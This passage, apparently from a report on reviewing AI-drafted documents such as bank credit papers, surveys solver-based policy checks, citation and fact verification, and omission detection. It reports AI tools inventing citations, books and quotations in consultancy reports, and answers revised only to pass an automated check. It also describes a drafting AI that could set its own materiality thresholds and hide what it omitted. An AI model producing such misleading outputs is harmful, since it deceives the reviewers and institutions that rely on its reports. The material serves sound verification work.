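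An and colleagues measured the service's reliability on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents. They checked each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. In its strictest setting, the service approves an answer only if three separate translations agree in meaning.

| Check | Wrong approvals, out of 558 | Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must agree | 10 | 169 |
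| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Three language-model judgements that must agree | 30 | 366 |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 |

Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4%, but a check that approved nothing would score 100%. The service did not verify 962 of the 1,131 correct answers (85%), and its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%.

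An and colleagues chose this measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. Someone reviewing a credit paper is more likely to ask how far to trust a sentence the service has approved. In the strictest setting, 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, or about 5.6%, so an approval is useful evidence but much weaker than "99%" suggests.

The test may also differ from real use. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, by deleting conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory ones, and a real chatbot's errors may be subtler. They also used the extracted policies uncorrected, which probably made the results worse. In a separate trial on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the extracted rules. The service then approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals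 fell from two to none. The trial had only 62 test items, about a third of which were kept out of the correction process.

A language model can also use the solver's explanation to revise an answer that did not pass. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Validity was measured by the service itself, so some of the gain could come from revised answers that pass the check but are wrong.

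### Exceptions and law written as code

A correct answer can also fail because a rule was badly translated, as happened with the airline's policy. The airline first refuses a refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then later allows one to passengers who were denied boarding. A human reader understands the later passage as an exception. The language model had turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so the rules both required and forbade a refund for a passenger who was denied boarding. When a chatbot correctly said that such a passenger could have a refund, the service reported that the facts were impossible under the policy.

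Someone can fix this by adding the exception to the first rule, but a long policy may have hundreds of exceptions. Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into executable code, lets its users write a general rule and attach exceptions that override it where they apply, much as legislators do. An and colleagues contrast Catala, whose users write the law directly in code, with their own approach, in which Amazon's service extracts logic from existing prose. Writing the code directly removes one automatic translation, but the writer still has to interpret the law correctly. A lending policy could likewise state a general cap, followed by the cases in which a senior committee may exceed it.

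Language models can also translate public law into logic. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test a method for this on the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. The method translates a provision into logic, back into ordinary language, and then into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the method identifies the faulty step and tries to repair it.

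As with any back-translation, a match is weaker evidence of accuracy than a mismatch is of error. If the first translation turned "a permit and an inspection" into "a permit or an inspection" and the later steps were accurate, the two formulas would agree despite the mistake. Someone still has to compare the English version with the statute.

### Rules in the decision, the prompt and the training

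A company can use formal rules to decide whether a document complies, to guide the model that writes it, or to train that model. Only the first use checks the finished document.

Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, use rules to decide whether non-disclosure agreements, contracts that keep information confidential, comply with a company's internal guidelines. Their system turns each guideline into a logical rule and a set of true-or-false questions about the contract. A language model answers the questions and cites the relevant text, and a solver combines the answers. One guideline concerns definitions of confidential information that are too broad. The system flags a definition if at least one of these conditions holds:

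- It covers written information without requiring a confidentiality marking.
- It covers spoken information without requiring written confirmation.
- It explicitly waives the need to mark or identify confidential information.

The system added the third condition when it rewrote the guideline to capture the underlying concern. The addition is sensible, but it changes what the company enforces, so a lawyer should approve it. PolicyGuard allows this review by letting experts inspect and edit each rule and question separately.

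Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 95 guidelines and five real contracts, with 475 decisions verified by the company's legal team. It was right 93.4% of the time, but a system that called everything compliant would have averaged 86.5%. The F1 score for breaches is a more useful measure, because it is high only if a system finds most breaches and raises few false alarms. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 out of 100, while the best of four ways of prompting the same model directly scored 42.9.

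Depending on the contract, PolicyGuard found between 66% and 96% of the breaches, and between 48% and 84% of its flags were correct. The lowest figures came from a contract with only five breaches. Across ten runs, 97% of PolicyGuard's decisions were identical, because the only step that can vary is the language model's reading of the contract.

PolicyGuard's advantage may shrink as models improve. The main comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In a smaller test with 40 guidelines and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 working from the unprocessed guidelines, while PolicyGuard scored 70.8 using the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if the scores were equal, PolicyGuard's explicit rules would let a reviewer see why it flagged a clause.

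*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings. Software first generates more than 80 formal rules about accounting, regulation and arithmetic, such as that return on assets equals net income divided by average total assets. The system then puts rules into the language model's prompt and instructs the model to check its own work against them. No solver checks the answers, although the system's full name includes the word "verified".

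The rules raised factual correctness from 90.4% to 94.7%, as graded by another language model. The questions came from the filings of four companies, but the paper does not give the number of questions, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement is due to chance. Most of the system's improvement came earlier, when the researchers gave the model a calculator, a programming tool and web search. Without these tools, correctness was 52.4%. A bank could use such rules to improve drafts, but it would still need to check the drafts.

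*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) uses executable policies mainly to train models. A program finds where an output breaks a policy, and the model is then trained on a corrected version. Ball reports 81% fewer violations than with a common method that trains models on human preferences, across 109,500 examples in six fields. Fewer violations would mean less work for a reviewer, but a model can still break a policy after training.

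CAPE also includes an experiment on whether precise rules make judgements more objective. Five people assessed 500 outputs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 when asked whether an output was good medical advice, 0.73 when asked whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them, and 0.98 when they ran an explicit policy and reported the result.

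Ball concludes that most requirements become objective once their context is fixed. The middle result gives this some support, since a narrower question left less room for disagreement. The last result is much weaker evidence, because people who run the same program should get the same answer even if the policy is bad. Medical advice can also recommend only approved drugs and still be poor. Similarly, a bank can replace "reasonable guarantees" with a numerical limit and get perfect agreement even if the limit is wrong.

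### How well language models translate into logic

All these systems depend on language models to turn sentences into logic or to answer questions about them. Published error rates can make the models look worse at translation than they are, because many tests compare a model's formula with a single reference answer. When a sentence has several legitimate meanings, such a test would mark some correct translations as wrong. "Every student read a book", for example, could mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, perhaps a different one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites a human audit in which up to 48% of sentences in standard collections had more than one legitimate reading.

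Clark and Katz had three small language models translate long, deliberately difficult sentences into logic, and only 23% of the 3,000 results matched the reference. But 1,288 of the results were not well-formed logic, and a simple syntax check would reject those before they could mislead anyone. About 40% of the remaining 1,712 matched. On three easier benchmarks, 66% to 74% of translations matched. Clark and Katz chose these models because they were cheap to run, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

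None of this shows that current models translate policies reliably. Grading can also be too generous, as it was when language models overrated a Lean translator. A bank would have to measure the error rate on its own policies.

### Checking a translation against a grammar

FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's system, checks translations without using a language model to judge them. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence, and a solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. FOL-Proof certifies the translation if a reading matches, and rejects it if the search was complete and none did. Otherwise it abstains, so the impossibility proof about translators that must always answer does not apply to it.

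FOL-Proof gave the right verdict on all 2,000 difficult sentences, half of which were paired with a formula containing one planted error. The best language-model judge, one of the same small models, was right 74.4% of the time and accepted about half of the wrong formulas.

The certificate is based on the assumption that a person could have meant any reading the grammar produces, which is not always true. For sentences like "Some director does not guarantee the loan", FOL-Proof accepted some translations that meant "No director guarantees the loan". The grammar permits that reading, but English speakers would rarely intend it. In a credit paper, the difference could determine whether the bank thinks it has any guarantee.

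FOL-Proof also leaves much unchecked. When Clark and Katz used it to screen translations for a reasoning program, every answer the program gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. One uncertified sentence was enough to block a question. The system handles only a restricted form of English, and its logic has no arithmetic, so it could not check the haulier's debt cap.

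### Rules that are safe to enforce or safe to rely on

A translation can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what the policy means. Suppose the bank's cap might refer to either audited or adjusted earnings. Adding back costs can only raise earnings, so any loan that passes with audited earnings also passes with adjusted earnings. The bank can therefore safely enforce the audited version, because a loan that passes it meets the cap under either reading. An investor who buys loans that met the cap can safely assume only that they passed with adjusted earnings.

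*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) calls the first kind of formula sufficient and the second necessary. The policy's wording leaves the cases between them unsettled. For the haulier, these are debts above £16m and up to £19.2m, which include its debt of £18m. The reviewer can now ask the policy's owner how the policy applies to debts in that range.

Their system, developed at Amazon, uses a language model to propose several translations and a solver to order them from strictest to loosest. To find a translation that is safe to enforce, the system starts with a strict one, and the language model judges whether the extra cases allowed by a looser one would still satisfy the policy. For the bank, it would judge whether a loan that passes only with adjusted earnings still complies. If the model wrongly rejects such loans, the bank's rule will be stricter than necessary, and if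 it wrongly accepts them, the bank may approve loans that breach its policy.

The guarantee therefore assumes that the model never wrongly answers yes. It also assumes that the model's answers follow the interpretation the policy's writers intended, which no proof can establish.

In a test on 20 security requirements for Amazon's cloud, experts judged all the selected formulas safe. Choosing the most common translation instead gave an unsafe formula in 25% of cases. Having the same model judge each formula as a whole, without comparing neighbouring ones, also gave an unsafe formula in 25% of cases and rejected every formula in another 30%. This suggests that the narrower questions helped, although 20 cases is a small sample.

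In a larger study of 152 requirements, Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe formulas. They inspected only the cases that an AI judge had flagged, so there may have been more. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed the translations, compared them and flagged suspicious results, so these steps were not independent checks. The software also assumed that its strictest formulas were strict enough. In ten cases none of the proposed formulas was strict enough, and the researchers found this only by checking the results by hand.

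## Checking factual claims against their sources

Whether the haulier's loan met the debt cap depended on the earnings figure, and a solver applies the cap to whatever figure it receives. Someone therefore has to check the facts in the draft against the documents they came from. It makes sense to start with the cheap steps, since a claim that fails one of them may need no further work:

1. Split the text into claims.
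2. Recompute every figure that depends on other figures.
3. Confirm that each cited source exists.
4. Read whether the cited passage supports the claim.
5. Ask whether the source is sound and current.
6. Check that the claim has kept the source's qualifiers.

Software can do much of the splitting, recomputing and searching. Judging support, soundness and qualifiers usually takes someone who knows the subject.

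### Splitting the text and recomputing its figures

A sentence often contains several claims. Suppose the haulage paper says, "Revenue rose 6% to £31m after the company won new contracts." The reviewer has to check the revenue, the growth rate and the explanation. The accounts may confirm both numbers but not mention new contracts.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) study how well people and AI agents check research reports written by AI. They count a sentence as supported only if every part of it is. They check sentences whole because software that splits them into separate claims makes mistakes. But small errors can be easy to miss in a whole sentence. For example, their checking agent approved a sentence that said several sets of test questions need multi-step reasoning, although one of the sets generally doesn't. A human reviewer can avoid both problems by marking each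 claim without taking it out of the sentence.

According to Huang and colleagues, a single report may contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take hours to check, so nobody can check them all with equal care. They grade claims by importance, giving the top grade to any claim whose removal would break the report's argument, and look more closely at those that an automatic checker flags as doubtful. In the haulier's paper, the earnings figure would get the top grade, and the company's founding year would be near the bottom.

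Recomputing figures can expose an error before anyone opens a source. In 2025, EY Canada, part of one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report on fraud in customer loyalty programmes. GPTZero, which sells citation-checking software, found in its investigation series *Chasing the Hallucinations* that the report contradicted itself. The report's executive summary values the world's loyalty points at $200bn and puts the unused share at 30–50%, but a later page gives $200bn as the value of the unused points alone. If the unused points are worth $200bn and make up at most half of the total, the total must be at least $400bn.

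A program can instantly divide one figure by another, but the check also requires recognising that the passages they come from are about the same market. In a credit paper, most of the important figures come from a few accounts, so a reviewer can list those figures in a spreadsheet and recalculate every total, ratio and growth rate.

### Confirming that each source exists

Searching for a cited work takes a minute or two, and software can check a whole reference list. Large professional firms have still published reports without doing this. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* says GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report were invented. Information Age gives a figure of over 70%, which includes citations with wrong details. EY Canada withdrew the report.

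One of the works it cited was a McKinsey report that does not exist. GPTZero traced the citation to a post from six months earlier on a financial technology website that listed the same report. A quick web search for the title could therefore have seemed to confirm that the report existed. The reviewer has to open the source itself, since another document that cites it may have copied the error.

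In one Australian case, an invented reference could enter a report after the research was finished. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. In a letter to the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its staff gave an AI tool their complete source list and draft citations and asked it to complete the citations in the required style. Staff reviewed the result and corrected some errors but missed others.

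The errors included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. She confirmed that neither existed, according to a journalist's enquiry among the papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, also found a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte's staff had used AI to shorten a summary of that court case "for formatting purposes". Citation checks should therefore cover the final version, after all formatting and shortening.

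Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true if staff had reached the findings before the AI touched the references, but a reader of the published report could not have known which footnotes staff had used. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review processes. Its first corrections were also incomplete. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the corrected report with another version on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

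Deloitte refunded about 22% of its fee of about A$440,000. The department's letter of 8 September 2025 asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Finance Department told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587. The damage to Deloitte's reputation may be greater, since the Finance Department also began reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved government suppliers, as Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports.

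Fortune (2025) describes a Deloitte Canada report that cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor. The firm said that it had not used AI to write the report, only to support "a small number of research citations". A document may therefore contain invented references even if its supplier, when asked, truthfully says that AI did not write it.

Expert review doesn't reliably catch invented citations. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found them in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Peer reviewers mostly read for the quality of the research, and a reference with a plausible title and familiar authors gives them little reason to check it.

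Software is well suited to this step, although it raises false alarms. GPTZero claims that its tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but admits that it also flags sound ones when it can't verify them online. A credit paper cites management accounts, property valuations and emails from the borrower, which are not online, so a bank would have to run the same check against an index of its own files.

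### Reading whether the passage supports the claim

A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* shows that a citation can be inaccurate even when its source exists. GPTZero examined all 45 citations in a report by KPMG, another of the four big firms, about companies that use AI agents to serve customers. Only five were accurate, 28 pointed to a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. The Financial Times also verified inaccuracies in the report, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations*.

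For the 33 sources it could trace, GPTZero also assessed whether they supported the report's claims. Combining its two lists gives this result:

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. The numbers are small, and some of GPTZero's verdicts are debatable. For example, it marked down one citation because the footnote seemed to come two paragraphs too late. But a reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have let through at least a dozen unsupported claims.

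Some of these claims used a word from the source in a different sense. KPMG's report cited a Microsoft article about the telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents at work, but the "agents" in the article are human employees. A search for the word would have found a match despite the error. Another citation, about AI agents on a Japanese railway, led to a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

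According to the journalist's enquiry, the Australian Deloitte report cited a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under a wrong title, to justify a recommendation about modular software design. The article argues against excessive conditions on welfare payments, so correcting the title would not have made the citation any more relevant.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps write damage reports on medical devices. The system checks that dates, serial numbers and amounts match the source exactly, apart from differences in format, so "2024-11-03" matches "03.11.2024". For ordinary sentences, it measures how similar the meaning is to something in the source, and passes unresolved cases to a person.

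The system detected over 83% of invented dates, numbers and other structured items, and 72% of invented statements. It compares structured items exactly, but it can still miss errors because it first has to find each item and match it with the right one in the source. It checks statements by similarity, which is a weaker test because a small change can reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, "The customer has given notice" and "The customer has not given notice" differ by only one word.

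Huang and colleagues compared several automatic checkers on claims from AI-written research reports. Checkers that matched claims with short excerpts from search results were right only 53% to 59% of the time, partly because the evidence for a claim was often spread across a document. One general research agent approved 99% of the supported sentences, but a third of the sentences it approved were unsupported. It tended to accept a source on the right topic even if the details differed from the claim.

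Their own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about the details of the claim. It was right 83% of the time with GPT-4.1, at an estimated cost of $1.16 per claim, and 87% of the time with GPT-5. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the human experts who set the correct answers revised them after reading this agent's arguments. Newer models would probably do better on the same claims.

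### Whether the source is sound and current

A passage can support a claim and still be wrong. DeepFact-Eval approved a statement that some researchers had proposed training a special model to evaluate long texts. The cited paper did say so, but it was describing somebody else's work. A human reviewer could find the error only by looking up that work, which had used existing models.

Tracing a figure to its origin can also reveal its age. EY Canada's report says that 72% of loyalty programmes had experienced theft or fraud, citing a company's 2019 post on one page and a different company's 2020 summary on another. GPTZero found that the figure seemed to come from a 2017 survey, so the two citations made one old source look like two newer ones.

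More recent evidence can change the answer even if the original study was good. Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in adults. A standard test collection marks it as true based on an earlier study, but later studies followed patients for longer and found a modest increase in the risk of cardiovascular disease. A reviewer has to know the field or search it to find the later studies, and then decide whether they measure the same thing as the earlier one.

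In the test of AI answers on Canadian case law described earlier, some answers cited a real judgment but presented a minority opinion as binding. A program can confirm that the judgment exists and contains the quoted words, but a lawyer still has to check which judge wrote them, whether a higher court has since disagreed, and whether the case applies in the relevant province.

For a credit paper, the questions to ask about a source include whether the accounts are audited, whether a valuation predates a fall in the market, and whether the borrower supplied the information. A source with one of these weaknesses can still be useful. A borrower often knows more than anyone else about its own business, but the paper should identify any claim that depends on the borrower's word.

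### Whether the qualifiers survived

Qualifiers are easy to cut from a summary because the sentence still reads well without them. Huang and colleagues give an example from a report on language learning. In the original sentence, perseverance was "among the factors" associated with better listening scores, and motivation and age also played a part. In the altered version, perseverance became the primary factor, with a citation to the same real study of 245 learners.

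A change of period can have the same effect, even when the percentage is right. One page of the EY Canada report says that fraud attacks on loyalty programmes have risen 89% since 2019. Another page says they rose 89% from 2018 to 2019, which is closer to what the source says.

Even people who build tests for fact-checkers sometimes leave out qualifiers. The collection that contained the claim about medicines also included, marked as true, the statement that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The evidence was a study that found no convincing association for *common* variants. The study's data suggested a higher risk for a rare variant, although the estimate was uncertain.

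A program can help by highlighting words such as "unaudited", "up to", "excluding" and "among" that appear in the source but not in the draft. Most of these omissions won't matter, but deciding which ones do requires knowing how the reader will use the claim. For example, a lender can ignore "approximately" in a description of a warehouse's floor area, but not "subject to contract" in a description of new business.

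### How well specialists check claims

The main experiment in DeepFact tested whether experts can do this work reliably. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published peer-reviewed research in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions within their specialism. AI research tools from OpenAI and Google, and one built on an open model, wrote reports on these questions. Each student then chose the three they felt most confident checking.

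The students then judged about 40 claims from each report, chosen to favour important and doubtful ones. A quarter of the items were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. The researchers designed the tests to include four unsupported claims for every supported one. To make an unsupported claim, they took a sentence from a report and introduced an error, such as swapping two studies' authors or changing "one in 1,000 bacterial cells" to "one in 300". The supported claims were narrow statements that both a language model and a person had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew about the hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

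Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the 143 claims in the final test set correctly, or about 87, despite reporting high confidence. Of the 143 claims, 120 were planted errors and 23 were supported. The students therefore found between 64 of the errors (53%), if they recognised every supported claim, and 87 (73%), if they got every supported claim wrong.

The accuracy figure depends heavily on this mix of claims. Someone who rejected every test claim would have scored 84%. Only 27% of the claims that the researchers had not altered were unsupported. Accuracy on an ordinary document could therefore be higher than 60.8%, even for a reviewer who missed the same share of errors.

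In the next stage, an AI agent checked the same claims. Whenever it disagreed with the current verdict, it presented its evidence, and the student decided which side had the better case. The researchers warned the students that either side could be wrong and didn't tell them how good the agent was. The researchers ran this stage three times, each time with a stronger agent. The students' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and then 90.9%. The "four rounds" in the paper's headline result are the students' solo attempt and these three audits.

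The paper also breaks down how the agents influenced the students. The final answers in this breakdown match the accuracy after the first audit:

| Student alone | Agent | Student after the audit | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
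| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

When a student and the agent disagreed, the student accepted the agent's correction 80% of the time if the agent was right, and kept the original answer 83% of the time if the student was right. This suggests that the students were weighing the evidence and not simply deferring to the agent. But the procedure sends a claim back to the student only if the two disagree, so it offers little protection against errors that both miss.

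The experiment cannot show why accuracy rose. No group of students rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from a second, third and fourth look. Some may also have come from the agents, which were stronger each time, or from the requirement, from the second audit onwards, that students write down their reasons for any change.

No student corrected an error that the agent had also made, but this does not rule out an effect of repeated looks. The claims that both got wrong were generally not in dispute, so the students had little reason to look at them again. A fair test would give a second group the same claims and the same amount of time, but no agent.

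The number of people was also small, since 15 reports in the test set at three per student implies only five students. Huang and colleagues found that the improvement in the last audit didn't depend on a few unusual reports, but their test could not show how much reviewers differ. The students may also be better or worse at checking than a bank's reviewers. In a pilot, the researchers found that senior academics were often less attuned to fine details than students, and that checkers were slower and less accurate even slightly outside their specialism.

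The students' solo attempt took about two-thirds of the total expert time. The three agent-assisted audits together took the rest, because each audit left fewer claims in dispute. An institution could follow the same order by having a reviewer record a verdict before seeing the agent's. The experiment didn't compare this with showing the agent's verdict first, but recording the reviewer's verdict at least shows where the two disagree.

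### The haulier's "one-off" costs

Suppose the draft credit paper includes the sentence "Adjusted earnings were £4.8m, after adding back £0.8m of one-off restructuring costs", and cites a note in the latest audited accounts. The arithmetic is right, since £4.0m plus £0.8m is £4.8m. The accounts exist and are current. The note describes "one-off restructuring costs" of £0.8m, so it supports the sentence, and the draft has not dropped any qualifier.

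However, the description comes from the company's management, who benefit if the bank believes that normal earnings are higher. A reviewer who opens the two previous years' accounts finds restructuring costs of £0.7m and £0.9m, also labelled "one-off". A cost that appears three years in a row looks like a normal part of running this business, so the draft's sentence is misleading even though it matches its source.

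The error matters because the loan meets the debt cap only if the bank accepts at least £0.5m of these costs as one-off. Suppose the reviewer asks what the latest costs were for and learns that £0.2m went on closing a depot and £0.6m on redundancy payments like those of the previous two years. If the bank accepts only the depot closure as one-off, earnings are £4.2m and the £18m debt is about 4.3 times earnings, above the cap of 4.0.

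Software could have found the pattern by searching earlier accounts for the same label, but only if it had those accounts. If the bank gave the drafting AI only the latest year's accounts, a checker working from the same files would approve the sentence every time. The reviewer would have to know that lenders look at several years of adjustments, and ask for the missing accounts.

Three years of similar costs don't prove that they will recur, because the company may have finished closing depots and cutting staff. Someone who knows the haulage industry could judge whether management's explanation is credible. In the meantime, the reviewer can replace the sentence with one that doesn't depend on the answer: "Management describes £0.8m of this year's costs as one-off, but the company reported similar costs in each of the previous two years."

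## Finding material points that were left out

A reviewer could verify every figure and citation in the haulier's credit paper and still not learn that the major customer in note 27 has given notice, because the draft doesn't mention this customer.

Unlike a wrong figure, an omission also depends on judgement. A ten-page credit paper has to leave out nearly everything in the borrower's files, from the age of each lorry to the address of each depot. A missing fact counts as an omission only if it is material, so someone has to decide which facts are material before anyone can say that a draft has an omission.

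### Who decides what is material

Auditors and securities lawyers have long had to answer this question, because company accounts leave out a great deal and investors sometimes sue over the omissions.

*ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), an auditing standard from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, counts an omission as a kind of misstatement. A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor sets the threshold while planning the audit, using professional judgement about what those users need as a group. A common starting point is a percentage, such as 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer. The auditor records the reasons for the threshold and must revise it if new information would have led to a different amount.

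Some facts are material even when the sums are small. The standard's examples include directors' pay and transactions with related parties, such as a company's dealings with its own directors. Small omissions can also add up to a material one, so auditors work with a lower figure than the overall threshold. A late tax payment, an ageing fleet and a dispute with a landlord might each be too minor for a credit paper, but a lender would want to know about a borrower that had all three.

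Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also accept a percentage as a first step, but they warn in guidance published in the Federal Register (1999) that it is "only the beginning of an analysis" and cannot replace a full one.

The leading American test of materiality comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case about a shareholder vote, *TSC Industries v. Northway*. Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024) quotes the court's explanation that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, even if it would not have changed the vote. This test suits a credit committee. The committee might lend to the haulier despite the lost customer, perhaps on different terms, but it would want to discuss the loss first.

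The court also rejected an appeals court's lower threshold, which, as Bracewell explains, counted every fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. In Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*, John White, a former director of the SEC's corporation finance division, says the stricter "would" standard helps companies avoid liability for not disclosing an avalanche of trivia. Similarly, if a reviewer insists on every fact somebody might want, few people will finish the credit paper.

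Under both the auditing standard and the American test, materiality depends on the reader rather than the writer. An auditor has to imagine the needs of a large group of users, but a bank can ask its credit committee. The committee can set thresholds in advance, such as "any customer providing more than 10% of revenue", and the reviewer can apply them and judge the cases they don't cover. The AI that drafted the paper should not set the thresholds, since it could then treat whatever it left out as immaterial.

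### Why AI reviewers overlook gaps

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models notice missing text in a very easy task, *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model had an average F1 score of 71%, and most scored below 50%. A simple file-comparison program could do the task perfectly.

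The researchers then inserted stray lines into the poems and code instead of deleting lines. The three models they tested this way scored at least 86% at finding the insertions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Placeholders don't help a reviewer, though, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omissions.

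Models have improved greatly since early 2025, but a more recent experiment on lists found a similar pattern. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to review answer keys with planted mistakes. The models found items that did not belong six to seven times as often as they found missing ones. A reviewer can check each item on a list in turn, but has to think of a missing item before noticing its absence.

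### A test on clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers detect omissions in clinical notes, a task much closer to institutional work. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which write a note from a recorded consultation. An AI reviewer can then compare the note with the transcript and flag problems.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement. Clinicians' notes could not serve as the answer key, because an AI audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 it examined. Instead, they had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and then corrected the note to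 match.

Clinical notes often state the same fact more than once, which made it hard to delete a fact completely. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the researchers' checks.

The researchers also had to decide how much each fact mattered. When two language models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, agreement between two models was 0.66. The comparison is imperfect because the pair of models and the set of details also changed, but it suggests that asking an AI for "anything important" without defining importance will give unstable answers.

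#### How ordinary AI reviewers did

Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of an AI reviewer, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing content, whether the reviewer gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often the reviewer rated the flawed note below its sound counterpart, with a tie counting as half. A reviewer that guessed would score 0.5.

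The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

Even these scores overstate real-world performance, because a real reviewer has no matching sound note for comparison. No version was usable when it judged one note at a time. Two versions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the sound ones.

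Better instructions helped only a little. Composo, the AI evaluation company where the researchers work, uses a reviewer that is instructed not to treat omissions as errors. This reviewer flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission. Deleting that instruction reduced the figure to 13.1%, while telling the reviewer to report significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. Each of the three versions also flagged 12.1% of the sound notes.

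#### Turning a gap into questions

A reviewer who is asked "Is anything missing?" has no particular text to look for. A model can answer a more specific question, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?", by searching the note. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of replacing the general question with specific ones.

Their fact-by-fact check has three stages:

1. A model that has not seen the note lists the facts in the transcript.
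2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported entries, and grades the importance of the rest. About 38 facts remain.
3. A reviewer looks for each fact in the note. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This check found 24.6% of the omissions (72 of 293) and flagged 2.7% of the sound notes (3 of 112). Each flag names the missing fact.

The single-call check combines listing and searching in one prompt and lets the model reason. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. Counting only notes flagged in at least two of three runs, it found 36.9% of the omissions and flagged 6.2% of the sound notes. It costs about a tenth as much per note, but a flag is only a low score, so a person still has to find out what is missing.

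Both checks did better on the omissions graded critical. The fact-by-fact check found 39.7% of them, and the single-call check found 58.9%.

The list of facts accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary AI reviewer the list but still asked for one overall score, its ability to tell the notes apart rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

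Averaging the verdicts also makes omissions harder to detect. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the total, so a credit paper could omit the lost customer and still score 97% for completeness. In one part of the test, flagging notes by their average found 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact found 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

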